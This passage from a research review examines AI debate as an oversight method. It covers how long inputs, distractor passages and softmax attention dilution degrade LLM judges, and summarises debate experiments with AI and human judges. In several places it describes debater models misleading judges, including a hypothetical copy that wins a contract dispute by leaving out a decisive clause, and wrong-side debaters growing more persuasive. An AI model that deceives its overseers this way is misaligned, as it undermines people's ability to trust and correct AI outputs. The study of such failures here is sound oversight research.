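Ten per cent of 128,000 tokens is about a hundred passages, while the contract has only a dozen other clauses about cancellation. At 100 tokens each, those clauses would make up about 3% of a 40,000-token contract. The nearest setting in the experiment is 32,000 tokens with 3% hard distractors. In that setting, Qwen3-Next 80B's accuracy fell from 92% to 88% on Natural Questions, from 98% to 97.5% on PopQA, and from 89% to 84.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts. These losses are small, and with 200 questions, none is clearly distinguishable from chance.

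In the same data, longer inputs did most of their harm by adding passages that competed with the right one. When inputs from Natural Questions grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next 80B's score fell by only 1.5 points with easy filler, but by 10.5 points with hard distractors throughout.

On HotpotQA, random Wikipedia articles lowered accuracy about as much as hard distractors did. Easy filler again did not hurt Qwen3-Next 80B, but with random articles as the only filler, its accuracy fell from 85% at 4,000 tokens to 69% at 128,000. Ordinary prose may therefore be a poor neutral filler for experiments with judges, at least when the verdict depends on combining several passages. Whitespace or repeated sentences would better isolate the effect of length.

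Gao and colleagues also measured how removing distractors affects accuracy, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the first test, they started with inputs of 131,000 tokens in which 80% of the filler was hard distractors, and removed hard distractors step by step. In the second, they started with 20% hard distractors and removed random passages instead. As the inputs shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both tests. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the filler in the first test and 97% in the second.

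In a further test, the researchers shortened the input while holding the share of hard distractors in the filler at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three cases. Once a fifth of the filler was distracting, the number of tokens mattered more than the mix. This explains why length can seem harmless when the filler is easy but important when the input already contains many distractors.

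### What the scores of newer models measure

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Developers publish long-context scores for newer ones, but many of these scores measure retrieval, which is only part of what a judge has to do. Hong and colleagues explain the differences between several common tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | What a low score can mean |
|---|---|---|
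| Needle in a haystack | Find one sentence that shares words with the question | Poor retrieval |
| MRCR | Find, for example, the third of several similar requests in a long conversation | Poor retrieval among near-duplicates |
| NoLiMa | Find a sentence that shares no key words with the question, often using outside knowledge | Poor retrieval or missing knowledge |
| LongMemEval | Find facts in a chat history and use them, for example to count the days between two events | Poor retrieval or poor reasoning |
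| Graphwalks | Follow links through a network that grows with the input | Poor reasoning, or a harder task at greater length |

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is the closest of these to a distraction test, because the wrong requests closely resemble the right one. Here are some published scores on its second version:

| Model | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
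| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | – | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 91.9% | 76–78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 59.2% | 32.2% |

The Gemini scores are Google's own, as Research & Development World reported them. The scores of 76% for Opus 4.6 and 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. The comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 comes from the site allthings.how, which cites Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. That comparison puts Opus 4.6 at 78.3%.

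Gemini's drop between 128,000 and a million tokens shows that a model's context window can be far longer than the input it handles well. Opus 4.6 did much better than Sonnet 4.5, but Opus 4.7 lost most of that gain at a million tokens, even though, according to allthings.how, it did better than Opus 4.6 on software engineering tests. A newer or generally stronger judge therefore won't necessarily be more reliable at picking the right passage from a long input.

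These scores all predate the models of September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a million-token context window for Astra and gives GPT-6.2 Astra as its replacement. The size of the window does not show how accurately the model uses it.

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI says the model can keep notes and search its earlier context windows when a session in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, outgrows the window. Earlier models had to summarize their previous work, and the summaries could leave out details such as why a fix had failed. A judge could search the record in a similar way to look up a clause without rereading everything, but this ability is not evidence that the model reasons well over a full window.

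Even a model with a perfect retrieval score could fail in the way Du and colleagues observed, by having the right evidence and still reaching the wrong answer. Judges may also need to notice what is missing. In the contract dispute, the first copy of the model wins its case by leaving out clause 41, and a judge that can find any clause on request still has to recognise that it should look for that one. AbsenceBench, which Hong and colleagues mention, tests whether models can recognise that a piece of text is missing, and performance on it also falls as the input grows.

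### Could an opponent's argument act as a distractor?

A misleading argument would probably harm a judge more than the same amount of random filler, though this is an inference and not a result of these experiments. Text tends to do more harm when it resembles the question. A speech for the wrong answer addresses the same question as a speech for the right one and often quotes the same source, so it resembles the decisive evidence much more closely than a random Wikipedia article does.

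But the judge needs to read some of this material. In the contract dispute, the second copy's objection draws the judge's attention to clause 41, whereas the researchers chose distractors that contained nothing useful. A debate transcript also identifies each speaker, which may help the judge treat a claim as one side's argument. An opponent's speech could therefore improve the verdict even if it makes the transcript more distracting.

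The size of the effect probably depends on how much else the judge has to read. In an 800-token debate, speeches for the wrong answer make up about half the transcript, but the input is short. The shortest inputs in Gao and colleagues' experiment were 4,000 tokens, and replacing all the easy filler with hard distractors at that length lowered Qwen3-Next 80B's score by 1.5 to 7 points. The risk should be greater if the judge also reads the full contract, or if the debaters have room to quote a dozen clauses each.

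The experiments also measured whether models answered questions correctly, so they don't show whether a distracted judge would get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or would only change how readily it accepts an answer. The distractors were text found by keyword search, a language model's imitations of the question, or sentences that researchers wrote by hand. Debate training could produce more harmful distractors tailored to a particular judge.

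## Why can attention lose the passage that matters?

Models lose accuracy on longer inputs, and lose more when the added text resembles the question, partly because of how attention divides its weights.

### From scores to weights

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention head, one of many small units that do the weighing, turns the current token's list into a query, which is roughly what the head is looking for. It turns the list of every token it can read into a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, which it passes on. The head then works in four steps:

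1. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's score.
2. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score.
3. It divides each result by the total, so that the weights sum to one.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up to get its output.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the softmax function. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so a token that scores one point higher than another always gets 2.7 times its weight. No weight is zero, so every irrelevant token gets some of the total.

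### One relevant token against many

Suppose one relevant token scores Δ points higher than each of N distractors, which all have the same score s. Its weight is

e^(s+Δ) / (e^(s+Δ) + N·e^s) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N)

To keep half the weight, the token needs e^Δ = N, or Δ = ln N.

| Distractors (N) | Weight on the relevant token when Δ = 8 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
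| 10,000 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 11.5 |

In the 40,000-token contract, a token from clause 41 with a lead of 8 points would get about 7% of the attention weight. The lead needed to keep the same weight grows by only 2.3 points each time the input becomes ten times longer, so an attention head that scores the evidence far above the other tokens can cope with a long input.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured how far apart scores are in practice. They gave two of Google's small Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap between the highest and lowest score in a head averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, so the lead of 8 in the table is larger than a typical head's. If the gap were still 5.7 on a 40,000-token input, no token could get more than 0.75% of that head's weight. But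 the widest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, and a token with a lead of 14.8 would keep 96% of the weight even against 100,000 distractors.

Veličković and colleagues also proved that this dilution is unavoidable once the input is long enough. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds a limit δ, no weight can exceed e^δ/n, where n is the number of tokens. They showed that such a limit exists for every head that attends to the whole input in a standard model with a finite vocabulary. The theorem doesn't give the length at which the problem becomes serious, which depends on δ.

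They then trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

### Distractors that score as high as the evidence

If k distractors score the same as the evidence, each gets the same attention weight as the evidence, which is at most 1/(1 + k). One such distractor leaves the evidence with at most half of the attention, and a dozen leave it with at most 8%. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the text, so it applies to an 800-token debate as well as to a long contract.

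The first few distractors also cause most of the loss of attention to the evidence. The first lowers the evidence's share of attention by 50 percentage points, the second by about 17 and the third by about 8. This pattern resembles the steep early losses that Gao and colleagues found when they replaced easy filler with hard distractors.

The evidence may not even have the highest score. In the contract dispute, an attention head that responds to words about cancellation might give clause 14 a higher score than clause 41.

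### The highest of many scores

Real distractors have varied scores, and the more there are, the higher the top score is likely to be. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 1,000 about 3.2 and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. For a large number N of distractors, this distance grows roughly like √(2 ln N).

Suppose the evidence scores four standard deviations above the average distractor. The chance that no distractor beats it is 97% with 1,000 distractors, 73% with 10,000 and 4% with 100,000. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turned this reasoning into an upper limit on accuracy:

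accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^N

Here a₀ is the accuracy the model can reach without using the evidence, and σ is the standard deviation of the distractors' scores, which average zero. If any distractor scores above b, the evidence gets too little weight to be useful. The chance that a single distractor scores below b is Φ(b/σ), and the chance that all N do is Φ(b/σ)ᴺ.

N in this formula is the effective number of distractors, meaning those with a real chance of scoring close to the evidence. It can be much smaller than the number of tokens. In the contract, these distractors might be the dozen other clauses about cancellation.

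The formula assumes that distractor scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Ghaffari and colleagues tested these assumptions in two small open models, using the attention each model gave to 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences. The bell curve did not fit Gemma 3 4B, and with 100 sentences the scores were not independent in either model. In Llama 3 8B, the highest score still rose steadily with the number of sentences, from 2.3 to 2.6 to 3.0 in units comparable to standard deviations. In Gemma, it rose from 2.3 to 4.2, then fell to 3.0. The researchers therefore treat the formula as a diagnostic tool rather than a way to predict a particular model's accuracy.

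### What happened with near-copies

To see how similar a distractor has to be to cause errors, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence stating a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 others and asked Gemma 3 4B for the code. The model was right every time when the other sentences were generic filler or gave numbers with a different label, such as a backup code. When the other sentences copied the one stating the secret code but changed the number, accuracy fell to 0% with 20 sentences, 7% with 50 and 0% with 100.

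The researchers then fixed the total at 50 distractors and varied how many were near-copies, with 15 trials per setting. The last column gives the limit from the formula above.

| Near-copies (k) | Accuracy | 1/(1 + k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The results match the formula about as well as 15 trials allow, but a perfect reader might have done no better. The paper describes the near-copies as differing from the evidence only in the number, so nothing in the text identifies the right code, and any reader would have to guess among k + 1 candidates. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a failure of attention from a question that can't be answered from the text.

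Two other experiments in the paper used distractors that a careful reader could rule out, and the losses were much smaller. GPT-4o had to find a fact hidden in passages from a novel, along with several similarly worded decoys. It succeeded in 10 of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences and in 8 of 10 with each of 300, 500 and 1,000. The drop could easily be chance, although every wrong answer was one of the decoys.

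In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had to answer a question, such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle, using one record among 300, about 20,000 tokens in all. Both were always right when the other records were unrelated. When the other 299 gave other characters' castles in the same format, Claude answered 89% correctly and GPT-4.1 97%. When those characters were also Baratheons, the scores were 100% and 98%. Only Claude's 11-point drop was statistically significant, and it rests on 36 answers because more than a third of Claude's calls failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 always cited the right record, even when it gave the wrong castle, so its few errors came from misusing the evidence rather than failing to find it.

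### Dilution inside a trained model

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. They compared it with a conventional search model, which represents each document separately and picks the closest match to the question.

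| Documents | Right document's share of one layer's attention output | At least one head ranks it first | Language model correct | Search model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so material from the wrong documents had largely replaced material from the right one. Some heads still ranked the right document first in cases where the model gave the wrong answer. (One of the paper's results tables gives figures near 100% for these heads at every size, which contradicts its detailed analysis.)

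Dilution across documents can't explain the search model's fall from 95.5% to 20.2%, because that model does not use softmax to divide attention among them. More documents mean more competition, so a wrong one is more likely to look like a better match than the right one. Dilution is a plausible reason why the language model did even worse, but distance is not, because the researchers restarted the position numbering in each document.

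Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% as the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000. The search model had a similar drop, but Gollapudi and colleagues did not inspect Gemini's attention.

### Why the middle gets less influence

The weakness described in *Lost in the Middle* may come partly from how attention layers build on one another. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a rule called causal masking.

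If each token in a three-token input spreads its attention evenly over itself and any earlier tokens, the third token's representation after one layer draws a third from each token. The second token's representation is half first token, and the first token's is still entirely its own. A second layer averages these mixtures, so the third token's representation then draws 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and only 11% from itself. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) identified this bias towards the start, and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a formula for it that holds before any training.

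Real models also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. In the three-token example, if each layer keeps half of the old representation, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token now has the least influence.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines these two effects with a third, which is that the common methods of encoding token order favour nearby tokens. When the theory's predictions were compared with the measured influence of each token in ten models, the average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.62 for a theory without residual connections.

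Most of these inputs were only 256 tokens long, and the longest were 2,048. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave open whether low influence in the middle causes wrong answers. Ghaffari and colleagues tested answers directly, using 40 questions with 20 passages each. Gemma 3 4B scored 52.5% when the right passage came first and 32.5% to 40% when it came elsewhere, including at the end. These figures are rough because there were so few questions. Hong and colleagues found no notable position effect in their tests.

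If position does matter for a judge, the order of its input could affect its decision. If the contract came first and the debate followed, clause 41 would sit where the judge uses information least reliably. A debater who quoted the clause would put a second copy near the end.

### Losses the formula does not explain

The formula for the weight describes one head at one moment, but a model has many heads in dozens of layers. One head can find clause 41 while others miss it, and each token in a 100-token clause can receive weight. A model that writes out its reasoning also attends to the input again with every new token. These additional opportunities to find the clause may explain why strong models' accuracy often falls much more slowly than the formula suggests. When Ghaffari and colleagues increased the number of passages from about 29 to 3,711, GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that needed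 two of them fell only from 66% to 57%.

Some losses occur without distractors. When Du and colleagues masked the filler, N was effectively zero, so the formula predicts no dilution, yet accuracy still fell. They link this to earlier research attributing a bias in how models handle different positions to training. On that account, the distance between evidence and question reduces accuracy by itself.

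Models could also recite the evidence perfectly and still answer wrongly, so attending to the right passage is not enough. Softmax dilution is one of several causes of failure, and the cause of a judge's mistake on a long input can't be identified from the mistake alone.

### Changing how attention works

One remedy is to sharpen the weights as the input grows. Veličković and colleagues divided the scores by a number called the temperature and lowered it when attention was too spread out, which widens the gaps between scores. Without retraining, this raised their single head's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The method helped more when they trained a Gemma model to use it, improving results on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. They call it ad hoc and recommend research into alternatives to softmax.

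*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes multiplying the scores by s · ln N, where s is an adjustable constant. The weight on the relevant token then becomes

1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

which no longer shrinks as N grows, provided that sΔ is at least 1. The method works best in models trained with it from the start, though existing models also improve somewhat.

Gollapudi and colleagues trained their document-finding model with this change, and accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%. The right document's share of attention in the layer they studied rose from 0.18% to only 1.9%. In a separate version, the model used its attention scores halfway through to shortlist 256 documents and ignored the rest, which raised accuracy to 18.8%. Both results are close to the search model's 20.2%, which supports dilution as the reason for the earlier gap. But this evidence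 comes from small models, and training them only to find documents made them worse at other tasks.

Sharpening attention multiplies the differences between scores, so it cannot separate evidence from distractors that score the same. If a distractor scores higher than the evidence, sharpening gives the distractor even more of the weight. The model first has to learn to score the evidence higher.

Other designs let attention ignore tokens completely. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can assign a weight of exactly zero. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, goes further with a layer that keeps only the best-scoring candidates and counts how many tie. After training on sets of up to 16 items, it found the largest item in at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items. The accuracy of a similar network trained with ordinary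 soft weights fell to 42% at 4,096 items. It recovered almost completely when Mohsenvand applied the all-or-nothing rule to the same trained network, because the network had learned the right comparisons but the soft weights had blurred them.

Mohsenvand also attached the layer to an existing language model with 7 billion parameters. Given lists of 1,000 family statements, the combination correctly answered every question about who was whose ancestor, while the language model alone fell to 44% accuracy. But the layer tracks every pair of items, so each pass takes about eight times as much computation when the number of items doubles. Most of the tests involved algorithms, logic puzzles and family relations, which have much clearer rules than a dispute over a contract.

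## What have debate experiments found about longer transcripts and more rounds?

In most debate experiments, extra rounds have not made AI judges more accurate, and weaker judges have sometimes done worse with them. AI judges also tend to favour the debater who writes more. But length alone is a poor explanation for many of their mistakes, because the transcripts have been short and judges often did better when they read a much longer source text.

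### Up to six rounds with the story hidden

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the transcript, in which software marked the quotes that matched the story.

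A standard debate had three rounds with at most 150 words per argument, so a transcript could not exceed 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens. A consultant could write 300 words a round, which kept the maximum lengths equal so that debate could not beat consultancy just by giving the judge more to read.

The AI judge was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy, 48% with no help and 92.5% when it could read the whole story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same pattern with four different judges, all of which did best when they had the source text. At these lengths, missing part of the evidence reduces a judge's accuracy more than having to read all of it.

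Khan and colleagues then ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. AI judges did best after one or two rounds. With more rounds, weaker judges lost accuracy, and the drop was marked for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed about level. With 400 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four points, so a small gain or loss could go unnoticed.

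Six rounds with two 150-word arguments each come to 1,800 words, or roughly 2,300 tokens. The shortest inputs in Gao and colleagues' tests of distractors were nearly twice as long, and distractors did little harm to the strongest model there. It would be surprising if GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could take in 16,000 tokens, failed at 2,300 because of length alone.

The consultancy results are also evidence against length as the main cause. Consultancy transcripts grew at least as fast as debate transcripts, because each round added the judge's questions to the consultant's 300 words, yet accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. Since added rounds raised accuracy in consultancy but lowered it in debate, in transcripts of similar length, the content of those rounds must have mattered.

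Questions did not have the same benefit in debate. An AI judge was less accurate when it could question the debaters between rounds, while human judges did equally well with and without questions.

### Does the wrong side gain as a debate goes on?

Since more rounds did not raise accuracy, Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive over time. When one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, the judge's accuracy equals the right side's win rate. The suggestion therefore fits the weaker judges, whose accuracy fell. It doesn't follow for GPT-4-Turbo, because if accuracy stays level, the wrong side wins as often as before.

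Another result in the same paper suggests that the side arguing for the wrong answer does worse with a stronger model. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model, called a preference model, rated most convincing. The researchers gave the preference model the debate so far, the new argument, and a stock reply that stood in for the opponent's next argument and only asserted that the opponent was right. The model then output the probability that the debater's answer was correct.

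With GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model, this probability fell from round to round for the debater defending the wrong answer and rose for the one defending the right answer. The ratings also varied more among the 16 versions of the first debater's argument, so choosing the best one discarded more poor arguments for the wrong answer.

Both findings can be true, because a judge that becomes more confident in an answer it already favours gives the same verdict, so accuracy doesn't change. The stock reply also made the preference model's task easier than a real judge's, because nobody answered the new argument. The same later rounds could confuse a weaker judge. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that long debates favour the wrong side.

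The human judges' mistakes suggest another reason extra rounds add so little. Inattention contributed to a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates, but poor use of evidence by the correct debater contributed to 67%. (A verdict could have several causes.) Often the correct debater never quoted a passage in the story that would have settled the question. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the correct debater failed to answer the opponent's points adequately. Only 9% involved a debate that was hard to follow even for an attentive reader.

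Debaters arguing for the correct answer also often repeated quotes from earlier rounds. Such a round lengthens the transcript by up to 300 words but gives the judge no new evidence. In the contract dispute, a second copy that never quoted clause 41 would lose as easily after six rounds as after three.

### Longer arguments win more often

In early experiments, Khan and colleagues had debaters revise their arguments in response to criticism. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether they won because they were better. The researchers then introduced word limits.

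To test how much argument length mattered, researchers held a debate tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The six debaters were GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, each entered three times with arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. Debaters with longer arguments earned higher ratings. The researchers concluded that AI judges favour longer arguments even when they are of lower quality.

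The tournament alone doesn't establish this, because a debater with 300 words can also include more quotes, and the study's stronger debaters used more quotes that matched the story.

The tournament also doesn't show how much accuracy falls, because the ratings combine debates where a debater was right with debates where it was wrong.

After the tournament, the researchers asked for 100-word arguments and rejected any under 70 or over 150 words. These limits still allowed one side to write twice as much as the other. GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to the target, but other models varied more, and Claude sometimes went 70 words over.

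People seemed to cope well with longer arguments. One preliminary experiment gave human judges arguments of either 80–110 or 300–350 words. Across all the human experiments with GPT-4 models as debaters, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. In a survey of 16 of the judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round.

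### From three turns to one

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the findings from QuALITY hold elsewhere. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Those six covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each turn had a limit of 150 words.

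Cutting the number of turns from three to one had no significant effect in debate or consultancy. This is a strong test of whether the exchange between debaters matters, because they spoke simultaneously, so the judge in a one-turn debate read two independent cases and no rebuttals.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate, which is supposed to work by letting each side expose the other's errors. They suggest that judges can answer QuALITY questions from the opening arguments alone, which would leave little for later turns to add. They also point out that the debaters weren't trained to debate, and that trained debaters might make better use of later turns.

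Gemma 7B did badly as a judge. In the tasks with a hidden text, it was no more accurate with debate than when guessing from the question alone. In the text-only tasks without a hidden text, debate made it less accurate than answering directly. Gemma did better with the full source text than with a debate of at most 900 words, which suggests that difficulty with long inputs wasn't the cause. QuALITY's passages average about 5,000 tokens, although the texts in at least one of the other two tasks were shorter. The researchers' explanation is that the model was too weak to learn much from the arguments.

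Even the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, missed points in short debates. The researchers read 24 debates in which it had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems in which the judge must decide which of two chains of reasoning is valid. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of those 12 mistakes. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge did not act on it.

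The other 12 debates were about questions that invite common misconceptions. Half of these mistakes came from ambiguous questions. In two cases the judge was inattentive, and the debater arguing for the wrong answer got it to focus on only part of the question. So a judge can overlook a decisive point even in a 1,200-token transcript, and shortening a longer transcript to that length would not be enough to prevent the error.

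Having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict, which also lengthens its context, either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning. They did not test whether the extra text itself lowered accuracy.

### One critique can be enough

Elasky and colleagues included a critic's response to the proposed answer even in their shortest debates, unlike the one-turn debates in the DeepMind study.

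They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as answerer and critic and a weaker one as judge. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything gets a poor score, even if most of the answers are correct. They also read samples of the judges' written reasoning to see how often a judge had checked the answer for itself. The table shows these rates for correct verdicts.

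| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Checked: answer alone | Checked: consultancy | Checked: opening-only debate | Checked: full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
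| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, but remained significant.

In the pairs where debate helped, judges were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than in consultancy. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones.

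Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94–99% of problems, so the rebuttals could have changed accuracy by at most six points. The judges also scored within three points of the critics at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic's opening apparently contained most of the information the critic could offer, so later speeches added little.

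In the contract dispute, the judge would learn about clause 41 from the first objection. A rebuttal could still matter if the objection were mistaken and only the answerer could explain why, but such cases were too rare to affect these results. Elasky and colleagues caution that they tested only the accuracy of verdicts, and rebuttals might still be useful in training, for example by exposing debaters to more varied arguments.

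The gain did not come from the extra text itself. In a preliminary test on the programming tasks, the researchers added a second consultant instead of a critic. The second consultant gave the judge more arguments for the answer but no independent check of it, and did not close the gap with debate.

### Why some judges stopped checking

The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs checked answers less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say these judges summarised the critic's objection as testimony when they should have verified it. For example, a judge might note that the critic disagreed about clause 41 and then give a verdict without reading the clause.

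The drop in checking came when a critic was added, not when transcripts got longer. Checking was rarest in the opening-only debates, at 16% and 25%, and rose to 31% and 53% when the judge also read the rebuttals. The same judges also checked more often in full consultancy than when they saw the answer alone. These rates come from samples of about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict, so their exact values are uncertain, but a fall from 82% to 16% is too large to be due to chance.

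The critics in the unsuccessful pairs were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even a judge that weighed the objections carefully might have gained nothing. Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, so the researchers can't tell from this experiment which mattered more. Because they tested only five pairs, they treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

### Short debates that made judges worse

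Carro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that even a short debate can mislead an AI judge. In their 600-word debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments.

People became more accurate, but most AI judges did not. Of the five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. All three small open models got worse, but only Gemma 3 4B's drop was statistically significant. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing, when given a transcript of roughly 800 tokens.

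These results don't show that people are better judges. The human participants started at 41.3%, and the researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic. The commercial models started at 84% or higher, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data, so their scores had much less room to rise after a debate and more room to fall.

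To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed AI judges to start from either a true or a false general belief about the topic, which brought initial accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the accuracy of three other commercial judges did not change significantly.

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy changed little overall, but it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the judge started from a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started from a false one. The debate seems to have reinforced whichever belief the judge was given. The instructions might have contributed to this, because they told judges to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

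Carro and colleagues offer several explanations for the mixed results, none of which depends on length. Debate may help most when it gives the judge missing information, as in the hidden-story experiments. It may also require a moderate gap in ability between debater and judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, and the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments. They didn't vary the gap directly, so the researchers consider this explanation tentative.

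### Do panels of judges help?

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debate several times and took the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy by about four percentage points, and more votes brought no further gain. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy slightly. Combining human verdicts helped more, perhaps because different people make different mistakes. Combining up to six, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

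Carro and colleagues also found that voting worked well for human judges. The accuracy of group votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

Majority voting did not significantly improve the AI panels' accuracy. Each panel had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to start from a true belief and others from a false one. Voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% with three copies, and panels of seven were not significantly better.

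Discussion among copies sometimes lowered accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies had to reach a consensus. Most of the decline occurred in panels where the majority had started with a true belief. In those panels, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Panels that mixed different models did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven copies it made no significant difference. One reason is that judges in the mixed panels were more likely to correct a wrong minority view and less likely to abandon a correct one. There, 27.8% of judges with a wrong minority view corrected it during the discussion, and 11.1% of those with a correct one abandoned it. In the panels of copies, the figures were 8.6% and 16.5%.

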